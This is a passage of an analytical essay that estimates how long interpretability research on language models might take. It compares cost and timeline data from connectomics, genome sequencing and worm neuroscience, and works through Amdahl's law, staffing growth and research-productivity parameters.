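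*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. The cost would then have fallen a hundredfold in five years, after falling 165-fold in nearly four decades.

The main reason for optimism is automated proofreading. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods, breaks down the cost of mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes:

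| Step | Estimated cost | If proofreading becomes 84 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $0.08–0.25 billion |
| Total | $8.1–22.1 billion | About $1.2–1.35 billion |

Google's researchers report that PATHFINDER, a 2025 system that judges whether a proposed neuron has a realistic shape, raises proofreading throughput 84-fold. Even if proofreading costs fall by as much, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would still cost $17 to $19 per neuron. Reaching $1 per neuron would also require much cheaper imaging and tracing.

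It also requires mapping many brains. Schons budgets $150–250 million for setting up a mouse project and $30–90 million for each connectome it produces. With the middle of both ranges, the cost per neuron depends on how many connectomes share the set-up cost:

| Mouse connectomes produced | Average cost of each | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $260 million | $3.71 |
| 5 | $100 million | $1.43 |
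| 20 | $70 million | $1.00 |

Schons makes the same distinction in *Building Brains on a Computer*, which estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, because the microscopes would already be in place. The figure of $1 per neuron is therefore an average over a long series of mouse brains, and no one has yet mapped even the first. Nearly $4 per neuron is the better figure for forecasting the cost of a single brain, and even that assumes that proofreading becomes almost automatic.

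### Reading and perturbing genes

The official record for genome sequencing is shorter but more consistent. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs since 2001 at the sequencing centres it funds. DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* reports that a human-sized genome cost over $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022, the last year in the series. That is a 180,000-fold fall, or about 350-fold per decade. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) notes that the data are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would make the fall larger, but by less than a factor of two.

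Most of the fall in sequencing costs came in bursts. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* describes the steepest drop, from about $3 million in January 2008 to $750,000 that October, as new machines began reading many pieces of DNA in parallel. A trend fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted it.

NHGRI's *Cost Categories* lists labour, chemicals, initial data processing, overheads and sequencing machines, with the price of the machines spread over three years. The series therefore includes the fixed cost of buying machines but not the cost of inventing them. The Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion, roughly thirty times the 2001 price of a genome, partly because it also had to develop methods.

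Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, claimed a $200 genome as of 2024. This price may not cover the same things as NHGRI's official series, so it can't simply be added as the next point. NHGRI warns that researchers, institutions and companies account for these costs differently.

Cheap sequencing is also what makes the large CRISPR screens affordable. Papers on these screens usually report numbers of cells and not dollars, so a cost per perturbed gene needs an assumed price:

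cost per gene = cells per gene × cost per cell + fixed cost / number of genes

The screens by Replogle and colleagues used about 100 cells per gene. If preparing and sequencing a cell costs 10 to 50 cents, the marginal cost would be $10 to $50 per gene, or $250,000 to $1.25 million for all 2.5 million cells. In the largest screen, 31% of the interventions had a detectable effect, so each detected effect would cost $32 to $160. These figures exclude staff and the library of molecules that target the genes.

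### What one patch costs

The cost of an intervention on a neural network follows from the amount of arithmetic in a forward pass. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of 1,000 tokens, this gives

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations

An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs these models, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The pass then takes 0.35 seconds. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, it costs

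0.35 × $3 / 3,600 ≈ $0.0003

Replacing an internal value during the computation adds almost nothing to this cost, so one patch costs about the same. A million dollars would pay for 3.4 billion patches.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which adds only a percent or two at this length but much more for very long texts. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count. The most optimistic assumption is the speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, and researchers who run a few prompts at a time with custom code may get a tenth of that speed. Each patch would then still cost only $0.003.

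Staff cost far more than computing. Suppose a researcher who costs $300,000 a year makes 10 million patches, and the computing costs about $2,900. Including the researcher, the average cost per patch is about 3 cents, roughly a hundred times the marginal cost. If the price of renting computers halved, the total cost would fall by only about half a percent.

### Finding features and labelling them

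Researchers have to find features before they can intervene on them, and training the sparse autoencoders that find them is a fixed cost. Google DeepMind trained over 400 of these for Gemma Scope, a set it released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, and reported using more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. That is about 6.3 × 10²² operations, which would take 44,000 accelerator-hours and cost about $130,000 at the speed and price above. The cost comes to less than half a cent for each of the set's 30 million or so features, many of which probably overlap.

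Storage may have cost more than the training. DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal values, which would cost around $450,000 a month at a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte. The 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, needed about 110 petabytes, which would cost $2.2 million a month at the same price. DeepMind released the results, so other researchers can use them without paying these costs again.

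A feature then needs a label. The usual method is to show a language model the passages that activate the feature most and ask what they have in common. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, compared the cost of doing this for 1.5 million features of GPT-2 in 2024:

| Method | Total | Per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, with Claude | About $200,000 | 13 cents |
| EleutherAI's method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.6 cents |
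| EleutherAI's method, with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |

These prices are two years old, but the formula for a forward pass gives a similar result. Reading 3,000 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model costs about 0.09 cents. At that price, labelling all of Gemma Scope's roughly 30 million features would cost about $26,000.

Many cheap labels are wrong, though. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8 for how well they predicted the neuron's activity, where 1 is perfect. Jing Huang and colleagues later found that even the high-scoring labels they examined had high error rates and little or no causal support. Features tend to get better labels than neurons do, but a label based on what activates a feature doesn't establish how the feature affects the model's answer.

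The more useful quantity is therefore the cost of a correct label:

cost per correct label = (cost of labelling + cost of checking) / share that are correct

If a person who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each label, each check costs $5. If half the labels are correct, each label confirmed correct costs $10, over 10,000 times as much as an unchecked one. Checking all 30 million would take 1,250 researcher-years, more than the high estimate for the field's entire history. Researchers would check a sample instead, which lets them estimate the error rate but does not tell them which of the remaining labels are wrong. Connectome mappers have the same problem with automatic tracing.

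### A hundred thousand to one

Tracing a zebrafish neuron costs about $100, and labelling a feature costs about $0.001, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. Using this cost ratio to convert timescales would be a mistake, because it would equate forty years of connectomics with three and a half hours of interpretability.

The two prices buy different kinds of information, and the main mistake is to treat them as equivalent. The $100 spent tracing a neuron buys its shape and connections, but not when it fires. In an artificial neural network, the connections are already available at no cost. The tenth of a cent spent labelling a feature buys a guess about when it is active, which neuroscientists need another experiment to find out for a neuron.

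The ratio would be more informative if it compared the cost of the same achievement in both fields, such as an explanation of one behaviour that correctly predicts what happens when researchers remove a part. In both fields, most of that cost would probably be paying the people who design the experiments and argue about the results. Salaries in the two fields differ by a factor of perhaps three or four, which is far less than 100,000.

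The cost of $0.0003 applies only to researchers who have the model's weights. Outsiders can pay for answers from the leading commercial models, but they cannot patch internal values in most of them. They work instead on models whose weights are public and have to hope that the results carry over. The number of cheap interventions on frontier models therefore depends on how many people the companies assign to the work.

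### How much the early decades count

Falling costs also change how much weight each past decade should get. Suppose a field spends the same amount every year for forty years, while the cost of one unit of output falls tenfold per decade. Each decade then produces ten times as much as the one before:

| Decade | Relative output | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.09% |
| Second | 10 | 0.9% |
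| Third | 100 | 9% |
| Fourth | 1,000 | 90% |

If costs fall by a factor of r per decade, the share of the last ten years is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r⁴)

For neurons, with r = 3.7, the last decade accounts for 73% of output. For sequencing, the share would be 99.7% if its rate of 350-fold per decade had lasted forty years. Growing budgets raise the share further. If costs fall tenfold every decade, the last decade's share is 90% with constant spending and 95% with spending that doubles every decade.

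The same assumptions give the number of years the whole output would take at today's prices and the same annual budget:

years at today's prices = (10 / ln r) × (1 − 1/r⁴)

If costs fall tenfold per decade, forty years of work shrink to 4.3 years, or to 7.6 years at the 3.7-fold rate for neurons. A claim that mapping neurons has taken forty years therefore corresponds to about eight years for a field that starts with today's tools.

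This correction applies only to the output whose cost fell. Biologists explained the worm's touch response in the first two decades of worm research, when every neuron was still expensive to trace, and weighting years by neurons mapped would count that work for almost nothing. The later fall in costs also depended on work in the early decades to build the machines and train the software. A new field can skip those years only where it can use the results. Interpretability researchers already have fast chips and inexpensive language models, but no inexpensive and reliable way to check an explanation, so the years biologists spent learning to check theirs should count in full.

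## Finding the step that limited the pace

A forecaster can convert a span of years into researcher-years, experiments or dollars, but the conversion is only valid if the resource being counted was scarce at the time. If 40 biologists wait ten years for a microscope, they put in 400 researcher-years, but 80 biologists would wait just as long. The forecaster can leave those years out when estimating for a field that already has the microscope.

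The bottleneck is the step that sets the overall pace, and it can change during a project. For example, biologists may get a microscope, spend two years taking pictures, and then spend ten years debating what the pictures show. Each period needs its own conversion into researcher effort, experiments and cost.

### Dividing up the years

Most of the time between a question and a settled answer goes to four things, and publication dates give a rough length for each:

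- Waiting for a tool lasts from the paper that poses the question to the first paper that uses the last tool the answer needed.
- Running experiments lasts from then until somebody publishes the data on which the answer rests.
- Interpreting the results lasts until the first paper with an explanation that later tests support.
- Acceptance lasts until a textbook or major review presents that explanation as settled.

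These dates are approximate. A laboratory has usually had a new tool working for a year or more before publishing it, and other laboratories may need several more years to copy it. The steps also overlap, because people keep running experiments with old tools while they wait for better ones. A year of overlap counts toward whichever step would have had to go faster for the answer to come sooner. Deciding which step that was takes hindsight and some guesswork, since a cleverer experiment might have made the missing tool unnecessary.

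### The worm before and after 2005

Optogenetics, the control of neurons by light, reached the worm in 2005. Until then, researchers mostly tested a neuron's role by killing it with a laser and seeing what the worm could no longer do. Light let them activate neurons in a living animal, over and over. The papers that Haspel and colleagues cite give dates for this and the other main tools:

| Published | Tool |
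|---|---|
| 1986 | Wiring map |
| 2000 | Recording a neuron's activity optically, through its calcium level |
| 2005 | Activating neurons with light |
| 2016 | Recording from the whole brain of a freely moving worm |
| 2021 | NeuroPAL, a strain with colour-coded neurons that researchers can tell apart |

The length of the wait depends on the question. A researcher who asked in 1986 whether activating one particular neuron would excite another had to wait 19 years, until 2005, to test this with light and calcium recording. Testing every pair of neurons in the head also required whole-brain recording and a way to identify the cells, which were not both available until 2021. Randi and colleagues published their atlas of these effects in 2023.

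If the goal is a model that predicts the worm's behaviour, about 35 of the 40 years since the wiring map were therefore spent waiting for tools, and the last 5 on experiments and interpretation. Worm researchers worked largely on other questions during those 35 years, so counting all of the field's estimated 4,000 to 20,000 researcher-years as work on the whole-worm model would greatly overstate the labour that has gone into it.

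Slow progress after 2005 also shows that control over neurons had not been the only bottleneck. More than half of the worm's classes of interneuron still had largely unknown functions in 2024, whereas explanations should have followed quickly if control had been all that was missing.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If a share s of the original time stays at its old speed and the rest becomes k times faster,

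overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/s, however large k gets. If a quarter of the work stays at its old speed, the whole job can go at most four times as fast.

Suppose a biological case took 40 years: 20 waiting for tools, 8 running experiments, 8 interpreting the results and 4 winning acceptance. Here is how long it would take a field with different advantages:

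| Advantage | Tools | Experiments | Interpretation | Acceptance | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Experiments 1,000 times faster | 20 | 0.008 | 8 | 4 | About 32 | 1.25 |
| Tools available from the start | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0.008 | 8 | 4 | About 12 | 3.3 |
| Both, and interpretation 10 times faster | 0 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 4 | About 4.8 | 8.3 |

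If the new field has both fast experiments and the tools, carrying the 40 years over unchanged overestimates the time by a factor of more than three. Dividing the whole 40 years by a thousand gives about two weeks, which is an underestimate by a much larger factor.

The calculation assumes that the amount of work in the slow steps stays the same. If experiments become easier to run, researchers may run far more of them and have more results to interpret. If they ran a hundred times as many experiments and studied every result at the old speed, interpretation would take 800 years, though in practice they would ignore most of the results.

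It is also too generous to assume that interpretability starts with all the tools it needs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compare their methods to the microscope, which let biologists see cells for the first time. Interpretability researchers have had access to every weight and activation from the beginning, but they only got attribution graphs, the method behind the Dallas example, in 2025. If the field began in 2014, that took 11 years. Anyone who enters zero for tools assumes that interpretability needs no further inventions of this kind.

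### Was data the bottleneck?

If a shortage of data held neuroscience back, interpretability should go much faster, because it has no such shortage. Haspel and colleagues conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along" in the attempt to build a working worm simulation. OpenWorm's developers knew a fair amount about the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming, but nobody had run experiments designed to measure how its neurons affect one another. The developers could not infer this from the worm's movements, because many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour.

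One of those colleagues, Konrad Kording, had earlier helped produce the best-known evidence that data is not enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system they could know everything about, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Engineers understand it at every level, from its programs down to its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). A group called Visual6502 had photographed a nearly identical chip under a microscope and worked out how all the transistors connect. The resulting simulation can run video games and generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

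Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal and studied the chip while each one started up:

- They removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves 385 that mattered to only one or two games, and a neuroscientist might be tempted to announce a "Donkey Kong transistor". But the transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game.
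- They compared the transistors' switching with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, although Jonas and Kording knew that those they examined had no direct connection with it.
- They averaged the activity in different regions of the chip and found rhythms much like those in brains. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- They used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly showed the registers, which hold numbers, affecting the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the effect in the other direction.
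- They compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them did little to explain how the chip processes information.

An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their wiring had already done rather better on the same chip. According to *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), the algorithm divided the transistors in one region into groups that chip designers would recognise, such as those that hold a value from one clock cycle to the next. Jonas and Kording call the result "superficially impressive" but far from an understanding of the processor.

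Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want, and an explanation of how this chip works already exists, which any student of electrical engineering can learn. They failed to get from the data to that explanation because their methods of analysis weren't good enough. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable, describes a similar failure. In it, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and concludes that a video card is necessary for a picture, which is true but doesn't explain how a computer works.

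Haspel and colleagues can still be right about the worm, because they have a different goal, a simulation that behaves like the animal. Jonas and Kording started with a perfect simulation of the chip and still lacked an explanation. A lack of data can therefore delay the simulation, and a lack of good analysis can delay the explanation even after the simulation works. Haspel and colleagues describe a validated model as a platform for the experiments that would build understanding.

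Critics object that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain, and Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too readily from one to the other. In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist argues that the two differ because engineers design each layer of a computer so that people working on the other layers can ignore it. Transistor designers, for example, don't think about the plot of a video game. Learning changes a brain gradually and as a whole, and training does the same to an artificial network, so the parts of both end up more closely related to things in the outside world. Brains contain neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston, and language models contain features that researchers can amplify with predictable effects.

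This is a good reason to think that the chip was an unusually hard test. Interpretability researchers can also isolate one operation, which Jonas and Kording wished they could do. A short question about Dallas requires much less from a language model than starting up Donkey Kong requires from a processor. But even the neuroscientist who defends the methods says they fall well short of a thorough mechanistic account of either a brain or a language model.

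Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, suggests artificial networks as a fairer test than the chip. Researchers can use a neuroscience method to form a hypothesis about a network, then test the hypothesis by intervening on the network. Some early results are discouraging. Neuroscientists have long assumed that neurons with strong preferences for particular stimuli are important, but in artificial networks these preferences mattered far less than expected and sometimes went with worse performance. Lindsay writes that recording technology "was never the only bottleneck". Artificial networks remove the recording problem entirely, so the natural next step is to measure the time people spend on interpretation.

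### Three hours per circuit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a rare figure for that time. Understanding a single traced circuit took "a few hours of human effort", even for a prompt of only tens of words.

Most of the work is reading the attribution graph, which shows how features affected each other and the answer. A researcher looks at examples of text that activate each feature, names it, and puts features with similar roles into groups called supernodes, such as a group for features related to Texas. The researcher then follows the connections between the groups and intervenes on the original model to test the resulting explanation. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups before measuring the effects of these interventions, so that they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

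If "a few hours" means three and a researcher-year is 2,000 hours, 10,000 prompts would take

10,000 × 3 / 2,000 = 15 researcher-years

That is about an eighth of a year's work for the 122 full-time researchers in McAleese's count, so the field has enough researchers to do it. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures take as long as the successes, 10,000 successful explanations would take 40,000 prompts and 60 researcher-years. Even the successful explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

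Longer texts are a bigger problem because current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. If the time per prompt grows in proportion to length, a text of 3,000 words instead of 30 would take 300 hours. Ten thousand such prompts would need 1,500 researcher-years, more than the high estimate for all interpretability research through 2026.

Reading also costs far more than running the experiments. At $300,000 per researcher-year, three hours of a researcher's time cost $450, which would pay for the computing for 1.5 million patches. Producing the graphs is no longer much of an obstacle either, because Anthropic released free software for doing so on public models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

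Researchers have since started to automate the reading. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) introduced a way to group features by how they respond to a set of related test prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the whole process, using individual neurons in place of features:

1. For each neuron, the system calculates which words in the prompt activated it and which answers it made more or less likely.
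2. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects.
3. A language model proposes several descriptions of each group.
4. Another model uses each description to predict the group's behaviour, and the system keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

Arora and colleagues compared descriptions written by people and by language models of eight groups of neurons involved in answering the question about state capitals. For the words that activate a group, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.78 for the human descriptions and 0.77 for the automatic ones. For a group's effect on the answer, it was 0.65 for the human descriptions and 0.81 for the automatic ones. People still had to choose how many groups to make.

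Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, asking a language model to sort a graph's features into groups based on their descriptions. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600. They estimated that a person would need one to two hours for a full graph. At those rates, annotating 10,000 graphs would cost $500 to $6,000 with the model and $1.5 million to $3 million by hand.

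The automatic groups seem good enough for simple questions. The system found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. When Patel and colleagues suppressed these groups, the correct answer became less likely, which is evidence that the groups contributed to the answers. But researchers already knew what to look for, and the model was small, with about 2 billion parameters. Researchers also knew the structure of the arithmetic problems, but the labels were too coarse to show that structure.

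Patel and colleagues also tried an open-ended search. They labelled 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, had a language model pick the most interesting ones, and reviewed ten by hand. Two of the ten seemed worth reporting. In one, the model under study was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". It predicted "Fork", and features related to rivers were active even though the sentence had not mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. The search saved a lot of reading, but nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so we can't tell how many good examples it missed.

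Amdahl's law applies to these hours as well. Suppose that grouping and labelling take two of the three hours, and that deciding what the circuit means and checking it takes the third. Even if grouping and labelling became instantaneous, 10,000 prompts would still take 5 researcher-years instead of 15. To gain more than this threefold speed-up, researchers would have to automate the checking too, and other people would have to trust the results.

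### Questions that full access does not make easy

Some questions about circuits may be too hard for any amount of automation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied the search for small circuits in a network that researchers can observe and change completely. They formalised two questions:

- For one given input, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network?
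- Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network for every possible input?

They proved that both are NP-hard. A method is usually considered feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A feasible method for any NP-hard problem would also solve a vast family of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no feasible method exists.

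One of their proofs turns a known hard problem into a neural network. Imagine a crowd in which some people know each other, and ask whether it contains k people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues construct a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two extra. They choose the connections so that the network has a sufficient circuit of

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

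neurons if and only if the crowd contains such a group. For a group of four, this means six neurons for the pairs, four for the people and the two extra, or 12 in total. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to find these groups, and nobody knows one.

The problem remains hard even when the search is limited to small circuits or slightly larger ones are acceptable. No feasible method can guarantee a circuit arbitrarily close to the smallest size, or within a fixed number of neurons of it. These results depend on standard, unproven conjectures that few computer scientists doubt.

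The proofs show that no feasible method works for every network, but the networks produced by training may not be among the hard ones. Adolfi and colleagues built their hard networks specially for the proofs, and they recommend looking for methods that exploit any regularities in trained networks that make the search easier. Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. One twice as large as necessary could still explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, and the proofs don't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit within a factor of two of the smallest.

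These proofs are a reason not to assume that full access makes every question about a network easy, or that faster computers will eventually answer the hard ones. But Adolfi and colleagues see similar barriers in research on brains, so the proofs don't imply that interpretability will take longer than neuroscience.

### Work that more people cannot shorten

Hiring more people shortens only some kinds of work. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, distinguishes serial from parallel research. People can work on different pieces of parallel research at the same time, but each step of serial research needs the result of the one before, so adding people doesn't let the next step start sooner. Soares worries that faster progress in AI uses up the calendar time that serial safety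 research needs, and that adding researchers later can't make up for the lost time.

With both kinds of work,

calendar time = serial years + parallel researcher-years / staffing

A problem that needs 10 years of serial work and 200 researcher-years of parallel work would take 20 people 20 years, 200 people 11 years, and 2,000 people 10.1 years. The simpler formula, which divides all the work by staffing and output, is the special case in which none of the work is serial.

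Proofreading a fly's brain can mostly be done in parallel, because different people can correct different neurons. Labelling circuits is parallel for the same reason. Inventing attribution graphs was more serial, because researchers first needed a way to extract the features that the graphs connect. Getting an explanation accepted is partly serial too, because other groups can't test it until they have heard of it.

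In the invented 40-year case, fast experiments and ready-made tools left 8 years of interpretation and 4 of acceptance. Suppose 6 of the 8 years are spent reading circuits, which people can divide among themselves, and 2 are spent on ideas that have to come in order. Ten times as many researchers would cut the 6 years to 0.6, but the project would still take 6.6 years. If all 8 years were serial, the extra researchers would save no time.

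Serial steps can still be much shorter in one field than in another. Worm researchers published calcium recording in 2000, a way to record from the whole brain of a freely moving worm in 2016, and a good way to identify the recorded neurons in 2021. Interpretability researchers introduced relevance patching in 2025, Arora and colleagues used it in ADAG in April 2026, and by that August, Patel and colleagues had tested their own method on circuits built with ADAG. These were smaller advances than whole-brain recording, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in speed. But each could follow quickly because the researchers needed only software and public models, and didn't have to build a microscope or breed a new strain of worm. A forecaster should therefore estimate how many serial steps remain in interpretability and how long each would take, which requires judging how large each step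 is.

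## Turning effort back into dates

A forecast for interpretability has to give a date, because people want to know whether researchers will understand AI systems before those systems reach a given level of capability. That date depends on staffing as well as the total effort required. Another 10,000 researcher-years of work would take 82 years at today's staffing, but about four if staffing grew very fast.

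Amodei calls the situation a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". In 2025 he bet on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates the MRI would come three to nine years too late. Anthropic has the more ambitious stated goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also argues that a one- or two-year lead over China could decide whether the MRI is ready in time, because the leading countries could use part of that lead to work on interpretability.

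A year or two can matter a lot when the ranges of possible dates overlap. Suppose a forecaster expects sufficient interpretability between 2030 and 2040 and a dangerous level of AI between 2028 and 2038. If every date in each range is equally likely and the two dates are independent, the probability that interpretability comes first is 32%. Delaying the AI by two years raises it to 50%.

### From researcher-years to years

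Let L be the field's present staffing in FTE, and suppose it grows at a continuous rate g. After t years the staffing is L × e^(gt). The effort accumulated over T years is the area under that curve:

E = L × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

Solving for T gives the time the field needs to accumulate E researcher-years:

T = ln(1 + gE/L) / g

The continuous growth rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 21% a year gives g = ln(1.21) = 0.191. E is the remaining work, measured in researcher-years at interpretability's rate of output, so it should already exclude the years biologists spent waiting for tools that interpretability has.

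With the 122 FTE counted for 2025, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Annual growth | 1,000 researcher-years | 10,000 researcher-years | 100,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 years | 82 years | 820 years |
| 10% | 6.1 | 22.8 | 45.9 |
| 21% | 4.9 | 14.7 | 26.5 |
| 35% | 4.1 | 10.8 | 18.4 |
| 200% (tripling) | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

The middle column is within the 4,000 to 20,000 researcher-years estimated for six decades of work on worm behaviour. The last column is equivalent to about a decade of neuroscience, if 10,000 people work on it full time.

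Growth makes the estimated date much less sensitive to E. Once the field has grown well beyond its present size, doubling the work adds about as much time as the staff takes to double. At 21% growth, going from 10,000 researcher-years to 20,000 adds 3.5 years. If staffing triples every year, the same change adds about seven and a half months. Halving the growth rate, g, adds more, 8 years in the first case and nearly 3 in the second. A forecaster who expects fast growth should therefore spend less time refining the count of worm researchers and more time estimating the growth rate.

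### How fast is the field growing?

The 21% annual growth rate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers all of technical AI safety. It is probably too low, because assuming constant staffing makes growth look slower. Even under that assumption, the ten interpretability organisations grew from 40 FTE in 2021 to 122 in 2025, or 32% a year. One commenter estimated that AI capabilities research grows by 30% to 40% a year. At 32%, the 10,000 researcher-years would take 11.4 years instead of 14.7.

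The row of the table that triples every year is about effective labour, which includes work done by AI. Nobody expects the number of people to grow that fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a way to calculate the growth of effective labour. The growth of research effort is the average growth of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. The inputs are researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI that does research.

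Suppose half of the spending on interpretability goes to people, whose number grows by 21% a year, and half to computing, which triples each year. The two continuous growth rates average 0.64, so effort grows by about 90% a year and 10,000 researcher-years take 6.2 years. Effort would triple each year only if computing took up nearly all of the budget.

Very fast growth also concentrates the work at the end. If effort triples every year, two-thirds of the 10,000 researcher-years fall in the last twelve months, during which the field grows from the equivalent of about 3,700 full-time researchers to about 11,100. Steps that must be done in sequence would be a serious obstacle in that year. AI that could add so much labour to interpretability would presumably also speed up AI development, which brings the deadline forward. The four-year figure assumes rapid automation, so it is comparable only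 with AI timelines that assume the same.

### Stepping on toes

The formula assumes that the two-thousandth researcher adds as much as the first. The economist Charles Jones dropped that assumption in his models of economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write his equation as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is the level of technology, I is the research effort at a given moment and θ is a constant. β describes how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. With λ = 1, ten times as many researchers produce ten times as much. With λ = 0.5 they produce about three times as much.

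Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the loss when λ is below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect. Two researchers may make the same discovery without knowing about each other, or companies may race for the same patent. This happens in interpretability too. Amodei writes that Anthropic found the use of sparse autoencoders "in parallel with others". That duplication wasn't all waste, since a method is easier to trust when several groups arrive at it independently.

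Published values of λ are all over the place. Jones and Williams work out a lower bound from the return on research spending, its share of output and the growth of productivity:

0.30 × 0.022 / 0.0125 ≈ 0.53

They chose deliberately low values for the return and the share, and treat about 0.5 as a plausible minimum. They cite the economist Samuel Kortum's estimate of 0.2 but distrust it because he used patent counts. But Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some sign of publication bias. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) follows Bloom and his colleagues in assuming 0.75. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 to derive one parameter and 0.14 to derive another.

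The disagreement arises mainly because λ is hard to separate from β. When effort and technology both grow steadily, the equation implies that technology grows at λ/β times the rate of effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has effort growing at 4% a year. Technology then grows by 1.29% a year with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, and by 1.25% with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a difference too small to detect in historical data.

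Erdil and colleagues show that such data contain little information for separating λ from β. In Bloom's figures for US productivity (the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital), the correlation between research effort and productivity was 0.974, so 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for this purpose. They estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. For computer vision, where they measured effort by counting papers' authors, the 90% range for λ ran from 0.29 to 6.

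They got a better estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions play each other. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. But they measured effort by the number of tests per day, so the estimate reflects the returns to running experiments more than the returns to hiring people.

More data from AI would not necessarily help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research effort and computing power grew together, so an estimate may overstate researchers' contribution by including gains that came from more computing power. Interpretability has the same problem because its headcount, computing power and the language models that label its features have all grown at the same time.

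Sequeira and Neves found higher values when studies measured research input by labour, as a headcount does. So 0.5 to 0.75 seems a reasonable working range for converting headcounts, with 0.2 and 1 as extremes to test.

### Applying lambda to both fields

Lambda has to apply to biology as well as to interpretability. If 200 biologists worked on a problem for 50 years, their effective effort was

50 × 200^λ

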